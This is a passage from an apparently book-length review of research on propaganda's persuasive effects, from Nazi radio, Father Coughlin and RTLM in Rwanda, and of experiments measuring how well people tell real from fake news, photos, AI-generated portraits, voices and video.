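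"Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany" estimates that radio reduced the Nazi vote share from 22.3% to 18.2% in September 1930, but raised it from 41.0% to 43.9% in March 1933, after the takeover. Among listeners who could have changed their behavior, the share who did so because of the broadcasts (the persuasion rate) was 36.8% in 1930 and about 10% in 1933, assuming four voters listened to each subscriber's set. The rate may have been lower in 1933 because the campaign was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio, and because it is easier to put people off a party than to win them over to it.

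Listeners can be persuaded at a high rate without being gullible. The broadcasts of 1930 warned Germans against the Nazi Party, which went on to destroy their democracy, and people who heeded them judged well. But after three years of such warnings, listeners could still be persuaded by the opposite message.

Part of the swing in 1933 may have been a rebound. Every ten additional households in 100 with a radio lowered the Nazi vote share by about 2.2 percentage points in 1930 and raised it by only about 1.3 points in 1933. The end of the government's anti-Nazi broadcasts might alone explain a gain of that size. Party membership figures are better evidence that Nazi radio had an effect. Radio made no difference to recruitment in 1932, but from February to May 1933 the party gained more members where reception was good. Some of those recruits may have joined more for a job than for Hitler's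 ideas.

### A radio priest turns on Roosevelt

Father Coughlin, whose speeches the Institute for Propaganda Analysis had studied, also changed sides. In 1933 about two thirds of his references to President Roosevelt on the air were favourable and none were hostile. In 1936 almost 80% were hostile and none were favourable. By then he had about 30 million weekly listeners.

Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, studied the 1936 election in 1,978 counties outside the South. Roosevelt's vote share was 2.4 percentage points lower where Coughlin's radio signal was one standard deviation stronger. According to a later Gallup poll, the same increase in signal raised the share of people who listened regularly by 12.1 points. Wang estimates that 70.7% of voters would have chosen Roosevelt without Coughlin's broadcasts, so about 8.6 of those 12.1 points would have been Roosevelt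 voters. Dividing Roosevelt's 2.4-point loss by 8.6 gives a persuasion rate of 28%, the share of those voters who changed their minds, with a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

The estimate that Roosevelt would have won 70.7% of the vote without Coughlin is hard to believe. Roosevelt won 58.4% in these counties, so Coughlin would have lowered his share by 12 points. But only about 30% of people listened regularly, and if 28% of Roosevelt's supporters among them had switched, he would have lost about six points. Using the smaller loss raises the persuasion rate only slightly, to about 31%, so the main result doesn't depend on the 70.7% estimate.

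Wang also compared pairs of neighbouring counties that would have received nearly the same signal over smooth ground but had quite different reception. In the closest matches, the counties did not differ significantly on any of 20 characteristics, including literacy and past votes, and the effect on Roosevelt's vote share was 2.1 points.

Coughlin became openly antisemitic in the late 1930s, and his weekly newspaper serialised the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*. Wang found that cities with a signal one standard deviation stronger in 1939 were roughly ten percentage points more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation, in 1940. This is a large effect, since only about 6% of cities had one. Signal strength made no significant difference to which cities had a branch of an earlier pro-Nazi group in 1934, before his broadcasts became openly antisemitic. The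 study can't show how much the forged *Protocols* contributed, because listeners also heard his speeches.

In a 1939 poll, people in areas where Coughlin's signal was stronger were less likely to listen to news broadcasts or read a daily newspaper regularly. This result is weaker than the others because it relies on average signals for whole states. If it is right, some of his audience were losing the sources they needed to check what he said.

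### Radio and the killings in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists who had seized power in Rwanda led a campaign to exterminate the Tutsi minority. Soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed at least 500,000 Tutsis. The radio station RTLM called for the extermination and told listeners that it was self-defence.

Rwanda's hills suit the method well because they block radio signals to some villages and not others. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared each village's coverage by a station that incited the genocide with the number of people prosecuted there for taking part, about 509,000 across all villages. An increase of one standard deviation in coverage was associated with 12 to 13% more participants. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total, to the station. Coverage by another station, which did not incite genocide,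 had no effect.

About 22,000 of the 51,000 were militia members or their accomplices. About 16,000 of these took part because people in neighbouring villages had reception. In interviews with perpetrators, researchers had found that the broadcasts persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

Critics doubt that radio mattered this much. Danning, in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, argues that reception is a poor proxy for listening, and that researchers need to know a population's listening habits before relying on that proxy. If hills scattered reception at random, the estimated effect of coverage would be valid even if few people listened. But a large effect among people who hardly listened would suggest that hills influenced the killings in some other way, perhaps by making villages harder for militias to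 reach. The result for the other station counts against this explanation, since hills blocked its signal too.

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus raises a broader objection, questioning the common belief that hate radio sparked the genocide. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* reports his view that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence, and notes that an average effect can't disprove it. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated what radio added during a genocide that the state was already organising, so his estimate doesn't show what radio would have done in a peaceful country. By that estimate, 90% of participation had other causes. The American Economic Association describes the economist Thorsten Rogall's study of one of them, a force of 50,000 soldiers and militiamen who travelled the country promoting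 the killings.

Taking part in the killings is also weak evidence that a person believed RTLM's lies. The station falsely claimed that Tutsis as a group were plotting against Hutus, but it also said, correctly, that the government would not punish people for killing Tutsis. A man could have joined in to get his neighbour's land while believing only the second claim.

### When propaganda met a hostile audience

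Adena and colleagues also studied German radio after the Nazis had consolidated power. They compared signal strength across German towns with the number of Jews deported before 1942, mostly after neighbours had denounced them, and the number of antisemitic letters sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. A signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 21% more deportations and 22% more letters.

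The effect of radio varied with a town's history of antisemitism. During the Black Death, people in many German towns murdered their Jewish neighbours, and historians use these pogroms as a sign of long-standing antisemitism. In towns with a pogrom in 1349, the effect of radio was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In towns where Jews had lived at the time but there was no pogrom, a stronger signal went with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters.

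The researchers conclude that listeners who knew the propaganda was false thought worse of the regime for broadcasting it, and perhaps became more willing to hide Jews. But deportations from such towns may instead have been lower because Jews who heard the broadcasts left sooner. Early departures would not explain the letters, though the average town sent fewer than two. A pogrom almost six centuries earlier is also a very indirect measure of what people thought in 1937, although using votes for the far right in 1924 produced a similar, less pronounced pattern.

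If the reversal is real, it reflects well on those towns but doesn't necessarily show that their people were good at telling true claims from false ones. They may have rejected the broadcasts because they knew Jewish neighbours and could see that the claims were false, or simply because the message offended them. Someone who rejects a lie because it offends them may be just as quick to accept one from their own side, like the partisans who stood by Henry after his forgery came out.

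Catholics responded more strongly than others to Coughlin, who was a priest. In counties with many Catholics, Wang puts the persuasion rate at 38%.

### Listening to a former enemy

Croatian villagers near the Serbian border could hear Serbian public radio, which made programmes for Serbs in Serbia. A decade after the brutal war between Croatia and Serbia ended in the 1990s, many Croats still tuned in, mostly for non-political content, but they also heard nationalist talk.

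*Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2014) compared villages that could receive the station with villages that could not. In villages with reception, more people voted for extreme Croatian nationalist parties, and graffiti insulting Serbs were more common. Listeners therefore did not simply adopt the station's opinions, which would have made them friendlier to Serbian nationalism. Some of the extra votes came from people who had supported a moderate nationalist party. The effect was small, with a persuasion rate of 3 to 4% in the 2007 parliamentary election. A laboratory experiment confirmed that exposure to the station made Croats more hostile to Serbs.

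These listeners knew the source was hostile and didn't believe it, but the broadcasts still changed their politics. They apparently treated the broadcasts as evidence about Serbs in general, even though a state broadcaster's statements reveal something about its government and very little about the listeners' Serb neighbors.

The best evidence that audiences discount a slanted source comes from newspapers. Chiang and Knight, in one of the earlier studies that Wang lists, found that endorsements of American presidential candidates were more persuasive when they went against the newspaper's usual leaning. When the *Denver Post* unexpectedly backed Al Gore in 2000, about 6.5% of the readers it could have persuaded said they intended to vote for him. Readers were therefore applying something close to Bayes' rule, but they had known the paper's leaning for years and could easily notice a departure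 from it.

Rwandans also judged stations by their past performance, with terrible results. They were suspicious of the government's Radio Rwanda, which had said little about the war with Tutsi-led rebels, but found RTLM credible. On the morning after the president's assassination, Radio Rwanda apparently played only classical music, while RTLM reported the news. Listeners had good reason to think RTLM was better informed, but that was weak evidence that its claims about Tutsis were true.

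### Did the effects wear off?

After Coughlin left the air, Roosevelt continued to do worse in the areas that had received Coughlin's broadcasts. If people learn to resist propaganda by hearing it, its effect should shrink over time, but this effect didn't shrink quickly. Wang told the American Economic Association in *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021) that many people surveyed still linked the Democrats with communism and with getting America into war. Wang also found that more literate counties were less susceptible, and suggests investing in education. Yanagizawa-Drott found signs that RTLM had the most effect where fewer people could read. Neither result shows that schooling made people better judges, because literate people could also get their news elsewhere.

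A study of 1960s right-wing radio programmes found an effect on voting that later partly faded. One of its co-authors writes for the Cato Institute that a county's Republican vote rose by 3% within two congressional elections after a nearby station began carrying one of the programmes. Listeners may have learned to discount the programmes or simply stopped hearing them.

*Competing for Attention* (Amarasinghe and Raschky, 2024) used accidental overlaps between radio frequencies to study the effect of Rush Limbaugh's talk show. Counties with more exposure to the programme gave Donald Trump a larger share of the vote. Its listeners had grown up with broadcasting, which suggests that experience with the medium was not enough to protect them from persuasion.

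*Primetime Satan* (Sobrino, Diaz and de Unanue, 2026) deals more directly with false reports. From 1983 to 1992, many Americans feared that satanic cults were abusing children on a large scale, and television helped spread the alarm. The paper compares 176 television markets by the strength of the local NBC station before the panic and by distance from the places where the main cases were prosecuted. By either measure, greater exposure was associated with a Republican vote share 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points higher in 1988. Votes don't show whether viewers believed the stories, and fear of crime might have had the same effect.

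Persuasion rates can't show whether people in general became harder to persuade, because estimates vary too much between methods. Two of the studies on Wang's list estimated the rate for the American television channel Fox News in the same election year, 2000, at 11.6% and 58%. A lower estimate for a later decade could therefore come from a difference in method.

Beliefs learned in childhood have lasted longest. *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked Germans, for example, whether Jews exploited their status as victims for financial gain. Extreme antisemites were two to three times as common among people who had grown up under the Nazis as in the whole population, even though most had lived in a democracy for decades. The increase was greatest in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before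 1914. The researchers think schooling was probably more effective than radio or cinema.

This study compares age groups, not places with good and poor reception, so its conclusion about Nazi schooling is less secure. People born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and hunger, which could have affected their views. The differences between districts make those explanations less likely, but they don't rule out that parents and neighbours taught the same prejudice.

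## Controlled experiments: telling real images and news from fake

In a controlled experiment, researchers randomly choose who sees a message, whereas hills helped determine who could hear Father Coughlin's radio broadcasts. Researchers can also show people a mix of true and false items and check every answer, which historians cannot do for readers of seventeenth-century corantos. The drawback is that participants know they are being tested.

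### Army films and the sleeper effect

During the Second World War the US Army showed its recruits a series of films called *Why We Fight*. The psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield measured the films' effects and published the results in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949). To test one of the films, *The Battle of Britain*, they compared soldiers who had seen it with similar soldiers who had not. Both groups filled in a questionnaire that seemed unrelated to the film.

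The film taught facts well. Almost four in five of the men who saw it knew that the British had protected their planes by scattering them around the airfields, compared with about one in five of those who had not. It changed opinions much less, and had almost no effect on the men's willingness to fight.

Some soldiers answered questions five days after the film and others nine weeks after. By nine weeks they had forgotten much of what they had learned, but the film's effect on some of their opinions had grown. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield called this the sleeper effect. One of their explanations was that soldiers at first discounted the film as propaganda, but their suspicion wore off as they forgot the source and remembered the message.

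Hovland and Walter Weiss tested this explanation in 1951 by giving students articles attributed to either a trusted or a distrusted source. For an article on atomic submarines, the two sources were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and *Pravda*. Immediately afterwards, a net 23% of students who trusted the source had moved towards the article's view, compared with about 7% of those who didn't. Four weeks later the gap had closed. In 1953 Herbert Kelman and Hovland reopened a similar gap by reminding people who had spoken, so people had kept the information about the source but stopped connecting it with the claim.

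The gap between a trusted message and a discounted one can also close because the trusted one fades, and it proved hard to show that the discounted one gains force. Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald found no such gain in seven experiments with 656 people in 1974. Greenwald, Anthony Pratkanis and others did find one in experiments published in 1988, mainly when people learned the reason for doubt after the message rather than before it, as they do with most corrections of false stories. A 2004 meta-analysis of many experiments supported this finding.

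### Separating judgement from suspicion

The Army experiments measured how far people moved towards a message. Testing whether people can tell true from false requires measuring both how well they separate the two and how readily they call something false. Researchers take these two measurements from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed partly from work on radar. A radar operator who reports every faint mark as an aircraft never misses one, but the reports are useless because they don't separate aircraft from noise.

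Suppose that news readers likewise find true items more plausible than false ones on average, with some overlap, and believe any item whose plausibility passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average plausibility of true items and that of false items. Bias, c, is the distance of the reader's threshold from the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means the reader leans towards belief, and a positive c towards doubt.

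Researchers calculate both from the shares of true and false items that people believe. They first convert each share into a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it. A share of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 40% becomes −0.25. Then:

d′ = z(true items believed) − z(false items believed)

c = −½ × [z(true items believed) + z(false items believed)]

Take a group that believes 80% of true items and 40% of false ones, and then hears a warning about fakes.

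| | True items believed | False items believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| After the warning | 65% | 24% | 1.09 | 0.16 |
| If the warning had improved discernment | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |

After the warning, far fewer false items fool the group, but it also rejects more than a third of the true ones. Its d′ has not changed, so the group has become more sceptical without getting better at telling true items from false ones.

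Counting correct answers would not reveal this. With equal numbers of true and false items, the group scores 70% before the warning and 70.5% after it. *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which one person believes everything, another believes nothing, and both get the same score.

Subtracting the percentage of false items a person believes from the percentage of true items they believe measures discernment fairly well in the middle of the range, but badly near the ends. Someone who believes 99% of true items and 80% of false ones has a difference of 19 points, and so does someone who believes 60% and 41%, but their d′ scores are about 1.5 and 0.5.

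Partisan belief needs a third measurement besides sensitivity and the overall threshold. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) separate both from myside bias, a tendency to accept whatever agrees with one's own views.

### Edited photographs, a generation after Photoshop

Altman told the Senate that people quickly came to understand that pictures might be photoshopped. *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (Nightingale, Wade and Watson, 2017) tested whether such people could tell if a particular picture had been edited. Its 707 volunteers had an average age of 26, so most had grown up with digital editing. Each looked at ten photographs, five of them edited, for as long as they liked. The edits included whitened teeth, a boat added to a river, a building bent at an impossible angle and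 a shadow pointing the wrong way.

The volunteers judged 66% of the pictures correctly, where guessing would score 50%. They accepted 72% of the originals and 40% of the edited pictures as unedited. Those who said a picture was edited then had to point to the edit on a grid. The squares they chose contained the edit only 45% of the time, against 24% by chance. People interested in photography did no better than others.

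In a second experiment, 659 people looked for the altered area in new photographs, even when they thought a picture was genuine. They spent longer on each picture than people had in the first experiment, but got only 62% right. They caught slightly more of the edits but accepted only 58% of the originals, many fewer than before. The photographs were different, so the instruction to search may not be the cause, but looking harder for fakes could easily make people more suspicious of genuine pictures too.

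Physically impossible edits were easier to notice than plausible ones. But Nightingale, Wade and colleagues (2019) ran seven more experiments in *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* and found that people were poor at using inconsistent shadows and reflections to identify fakes. Viewers may have improved since 1990, but they were still not good at spotting edits.

### Headlines

People are better at telling real from fake with news than with images. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of real headlines, some true and some that fact-checkers had found false. People rated the true news as more accurate in 298 of 303 comparisons. The average difference was 1.12 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. Where data on individuals were available,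 about 80% of people rated true news as more accurate than false news.

Participants erred towards doubt. Their ratings of true headlines were further from the right answer than their ratings of false ones, by 0.32 standard deviations. Whether news suited their politics did not significantly affect how well they told true from false, but it did affect how sceptical they were. They were too sceptical of news that went against their side, and neither clearly sceptical nor clearly gullible about news that suited it. This partisan bias is mild, and much less alarming than the history of the Popish Plot would suggest.

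But as Pfänder and Altay point out, the false headlines came mostly from fact-checking websites such as Snopes, which choose stories that somebody already suspects. In three of the articles, researchers collected headlines as outlets published them, and participants and fact-checkers judged them while they were fresh. The 10,170 Americans in those studies were worse at telling true from false than people in the other studies, and they leaned towards belief. Historians of forgery face the same bias towards cases that somebody already suspected.

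People who judge headlines well may also not be good at detecting forged recordings. The Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?*, on a meta-analysis of 31 American studies, reports that older adults are better than younger ones at distinguishing true news from false. But *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a large study in which older people were easier to fool with faked voices.

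### Faces, voices and video

The results for AI-generated images vary widely. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes a large online test, begun in August 2025, in which people judged portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 one at a time. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which analyses human results on portraits from the same two generators, reports that 1,667 people recognised 85.7% of the real photographs and 84.7% of the fakes. More confident people tended to be more accurate. The best AI models now beat young adults at the task, but the models' confidence still matches their accuracy less closely than young adults' confidence does.

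At the other extreme, Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found that 165 people were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Pavão had chosen difficult images from the generator MidJourney, so the average reflects the difficulty of the images as much as the ability of the people. The participants also took only about seven seconds per picture, whereas Nightingale's took more than 40 on average.

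So far there is little sign that ordinary exposure to AI-generated content teaches people to spot fakes, though Altman has argued that people should see some generated video so that society can adjust. *Human vs. AI* (2024) reviews earlier tests, with average scores of 49% and 61%, in which people who had seen AI-generated content before did not do significantly better. Pavão's participants improved little when they repeated the test.

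The best evidence on change over time comes from studies of voices. A 2021 study asked 472 people to distinguish genuine speech from computer-made speech, and *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) reports a new test with newer fakes. Listeners in 2021 caught 72.9% of the fakes and accepted 72.7% of the genuine recordings. In the new test they caught 71.2% of the fakes but accepted only 64.1% of the genuine recordings. Listeners' ability to tell the two apart, measured by d′, fell from 1.21 to 0.92, and they became more inclined to doubt what they heard. The detection rate for fakes alone would barely show this change.

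The two tests used different people and recordings, and the fakes had improved, so part of the fall was probably unavoidable. Voices from commercial services were among the hardest to detect, and listeners caught less than two thirds of them. Accuracy did rise over successive rounds, so practice on the task itself helps. The survey of AI voices describes an experiment in which listeners judged a cloned voice to be the same person as the real speaker about 80% of the time, and correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

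For video, *Synthetic Realities* (2026) tested 87 people on real footage and on clips from Google's Veo 3 and two other generators. They judged 60% correctly. They recognised 79% of the AI clips animated from a still picture, but only 43% of those generated from a written description. They accepted 64% of the real footage as real. The paper reports a "consistent bias toward assuming synthetic origins", but by these averages people called slightly more than half of all the clips real. The bias may be limited to nature scenes, which people often mistook for AI.

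The table puts these tests on one scale using d′ and c, calculated from each group's average percentages. These values differ slightly from averages of individual scores.

| Test | Real items believed | Fakes believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited photographs, 2017, first experiment | 72% | 40% | 0.84 | −0.16 |
| Edited photographs, 2017, second experiment | 58% | 35% | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| AI portraits, from August 2025 | 86% | 15% | 2.09 | −0.02 |
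| Voices, 2021 | 73% | 27% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| Voices, 2026 | 64% | 29% | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| AI video, 2026, all generators | 64% | 43% | 0.53 | −0.09 |

The rows show no steady trend, and comparisons across different media are weak evidence about learning. People seem to do well when a generator has a recognisable style, as ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 did, but that skill goes out of date when the next model appears, much as a month-old counterfeit detector was out of date for a nineteenth-century cashier.

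Overconfidence may be the more practical worry. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) used 21 pairs of videos on everyday topics, each matching a human-made video with one generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. People who overestimated their ability to tell them apart were more willing to share the videos.

### Warnings, labels and lessons

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested three common remedies for misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each person saw two imitation Facebook posts. Depending on the group, the posts contained fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news coverage of misinformation. A control group saw posts with none of these. Everyone then rated several true and false claims.

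In the United States, a fact-check that named the politician responsible lowered belief in false claims by 0.35 points and in true claims by 0.11. A fact-check that concentrated on the claim worked even better and did not significantly lower belief in true claims. No other measure improved discernment in any country. Tips for spotting biased news lowered Americans' belief in true claims but did not significantly lower their belief in false ones. In Poland, news coverage that stressed the danger of misinformation made people worse at telling true from false. None of the measures had a significant effect in Hong Kong.

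Participants saw only two Facebook posts, and more than a third failed a check on whether they had noticed what the posts were about. When Hoes and colleagues questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects had gone, including the added scepticism. Two posts probably don't help or harm anyone's judgement for long. Years of alarming coverage could have a more lasting effect, though a survey experiment can't show that.

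Labels can have the same side effect. Altay and the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi found that people are more sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines are true or a person wrote them. Readers seem to treat the label as a warning, although how a headline was made is weak evidence of whether it is true. Lessons don't always have this effect. Altay, Andrea De Angelis and Hoes reported in 2024 that tips on recognising reliable news helped people tell true news from false and raised their trust in traditional media.

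Researchers disagree most about psychological inoculation, which uses games and short videos to teach people manipulators' tricks before they meet them. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis tried something similar with its seven propaganda devices. An early reanalysis of a few experiments with two such games found that players became more likely to call everything false, but no better at telling true from false. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos made people better at telling true from false without making them more sceptical in general.

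Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, says the newer analysis directly rebuts the earlier one. It compares curves that plot belief in true items against belief in false ones at every possible threshold. If training only made people more suspicious, they would move along the same curve. Instead, the trained group's curve lies above the untrained group's, so at any given rate of belief in false items, trained people believe more of the true ones. But another pooled analysis, of 30 experiments with 30,530 people, found that inoculation and media literacy training produced no gain in discrimination, only a stricter threshold. Pfänder and Altay, presenting their plans for a further meta-analysis in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (2025), concluded that it was not yet clear whether such remedies help people discriminate or only make them more sceptical.

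Training with many examples looks more promising for images. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports a 2024 experiment with US government analysts. After an expert spent 30 minutes pointing out patterns in 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones, the analysts were better at telling the two apart. Earlier training had helped people catch fakes but not recognise real pictures. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people who had seen a few examples recognised 56% of AI images, up from 42%, and 82% of real ones, up from 78%. Their d′ roughly doubled, from 0.56 to 1.06, though some of the gain may have come from taking the test twice.

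Both results come from people tested soon after the lesson, on images that resembled the examples. Intelligence analysts also judge evidence for a living, so their gains may not carry over to the general public. Still, teaching improved people's judgments of real and fake images together by as much as the optimist claim requires.

### Calling real evidence fake

If people doubt genuine recordings, a guilty politician should be able to benefit. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), which reports five experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a real story about one of four former politicians, two from each party, who had made offensive or embarrassing remarks. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story false. One version of the reply said that nobody can know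 what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

After written reports, both denials raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with silence. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no denial opposed the politician, versus 32 to 34% of those who saw one. Even supporters of the other party softened somewhat toward the politician.

Video was much harder to deny. Claiming that a clip was a deepfake and that nobody can know what is true did not raise support for the politician in either video experiment. Blaming opponents also failed in 2021, but it raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022, just after the midterm elections. By then 92% of participants had heard of deepfakes, up from 78%, which may be one reason. The sample was also different, and partisan feeling may have been stronger.

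The dividend was also limited. Claiming the story was fake worked better than apologizing but only about as well as denying it, so much of the benefit may come from denial itself, which is much older than deepfakes. The replies did not reduce trust in the media, and in the earlier experiments they had no clear effect on belief in the scandal. In the last experiment, where participants were asked directly whether the politician had "really said" the words, belief fell from 44% to about 35%. A fact-check could also cancel the politician's gain.

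Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a different result for video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people, recruited on German-language social media, a genuine clip of an American politician slurring a speech, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Some participants then read a statement calling the clip a deepfake, and others read an apology. Politicians who blamed a deepfake scored 4.4 and 4.1 on a seven-point scale of leadership ability, while those who apologised scored about 3.

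That comparison cannot show whether the lie helped or the apology hurt, because nobody saw the clip without a reply. The sample was also small and consisted mostly of students who had probably never heard of either politician. Even after reading one politician's apology, which admitted the footage was real, viewers on average rated the clip 4.1 on a scale where 4 meant undecided about whether it was technically manipulated.

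Fake video can also do harm on its own. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment in which some of the 2,085 participants saw made-up scandals about an innocent politician. Fake videos damaged the politician's reputation whether they were made with AI or older editing tricks, while fakes in text alone did not. Fact-checks reduced the damage. These results fit those of Schiff and colleagues, because people who trust video more than text will be harder to talk out of believing a real clip and easier to fool with a fake one. Schiff and colleagues ran all their experiments before anyone could make realistic video from a typed sentence. If people stop trusting video more than text, the liar's dividend could extend to video.

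### What people say about their own trust

Surveys suggest that many people already doubt what they see. In a 2019 survey that Schiff and colleagues cite, 90% of Americans said that altered videos and images cause confusion. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that about three quarters of Americans thought it very or extremely important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text, but just over half had little or no confidence that they could.

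That modesty is justified for most of the tests above, but a survey can't show whether people act on it when they see a particular clip. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, cites research on social media users who accepted AI-generated content cautiously but overestimated their ability to recognise it. Low trust doesn't imply good judgement either. In the control groups of Schiff's experiments, only 23 to 33% said they trusted the media. Like the answers to Gallup's 1939 question about news from Europe, these answers show people's attitude towards a whole category, not how well they tell real items from fake ones.

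### What a short test leaves out

Most of these tests remove the source, the clue that mattered most in earlier centuries. Schiff and colleagues cropped the broadcasters' banners from their clips so that viewers would concentrate on the politician. Tests of AI images usually show a picture without saying where it came from. Pfänder and Altay suggest that outside the laboratory, people may protect themselves less by detecting false news than by avoiding outlets with bad reputations. A viewer who scores 54% on anonymous pictures might still rarely be fooled, just as a grocer who could not spot a good forgery could refuse notes from banks he didn't know.

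It is a little discouraging that people were no better at telling true headlines from false ones in studies that showed the source than in studies that did not. But this comparison is across different studies, and seeing a logo on an unfamiliar headline is a poor substitute for years of reading the same newspaper.

The experiments also lack stakes. Nightingale's volunteers lost nothing by accepting a false picture, whereas a merchant who accepted a false banknote lost its value. People might judge better with money at risk, or worse if somebody is hurrying them. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tests real and synthetic voices reading telephone scam scripts, because most voice tests use short clips without context. A caller who claims to be a grandson in trouble gives the listener a reason to panic. The listener can also hang up and call the grandson, which listening tests don't allow.

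The proportion of fakes also matters. In many tests about half the items are fake, the same share Farid estimates for widely viewed content online, but most people's news contains far fewer fakes. If one recording in 100 were fake and listeners behaved as they did in the 2026 voice test, then out of 10,000 recordings they would correctly reject 71 fakes and wrongly reject about 3,550 genuine ones. People would probably become more trusting if they met so few fakes, but those who had just watched a programme about deepfakes might not.

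Time is the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. Hoes and colleagues found no remaining effect after a week, while the sleeper effect took nine weeks to appear in Hovland's soldiers. Traders took years to learn which new banks would pay, and they learned because they could test each bank again. A volunteer who sees 20 pictures from strangers in a few minutes has no chance to learn which of them to trust.
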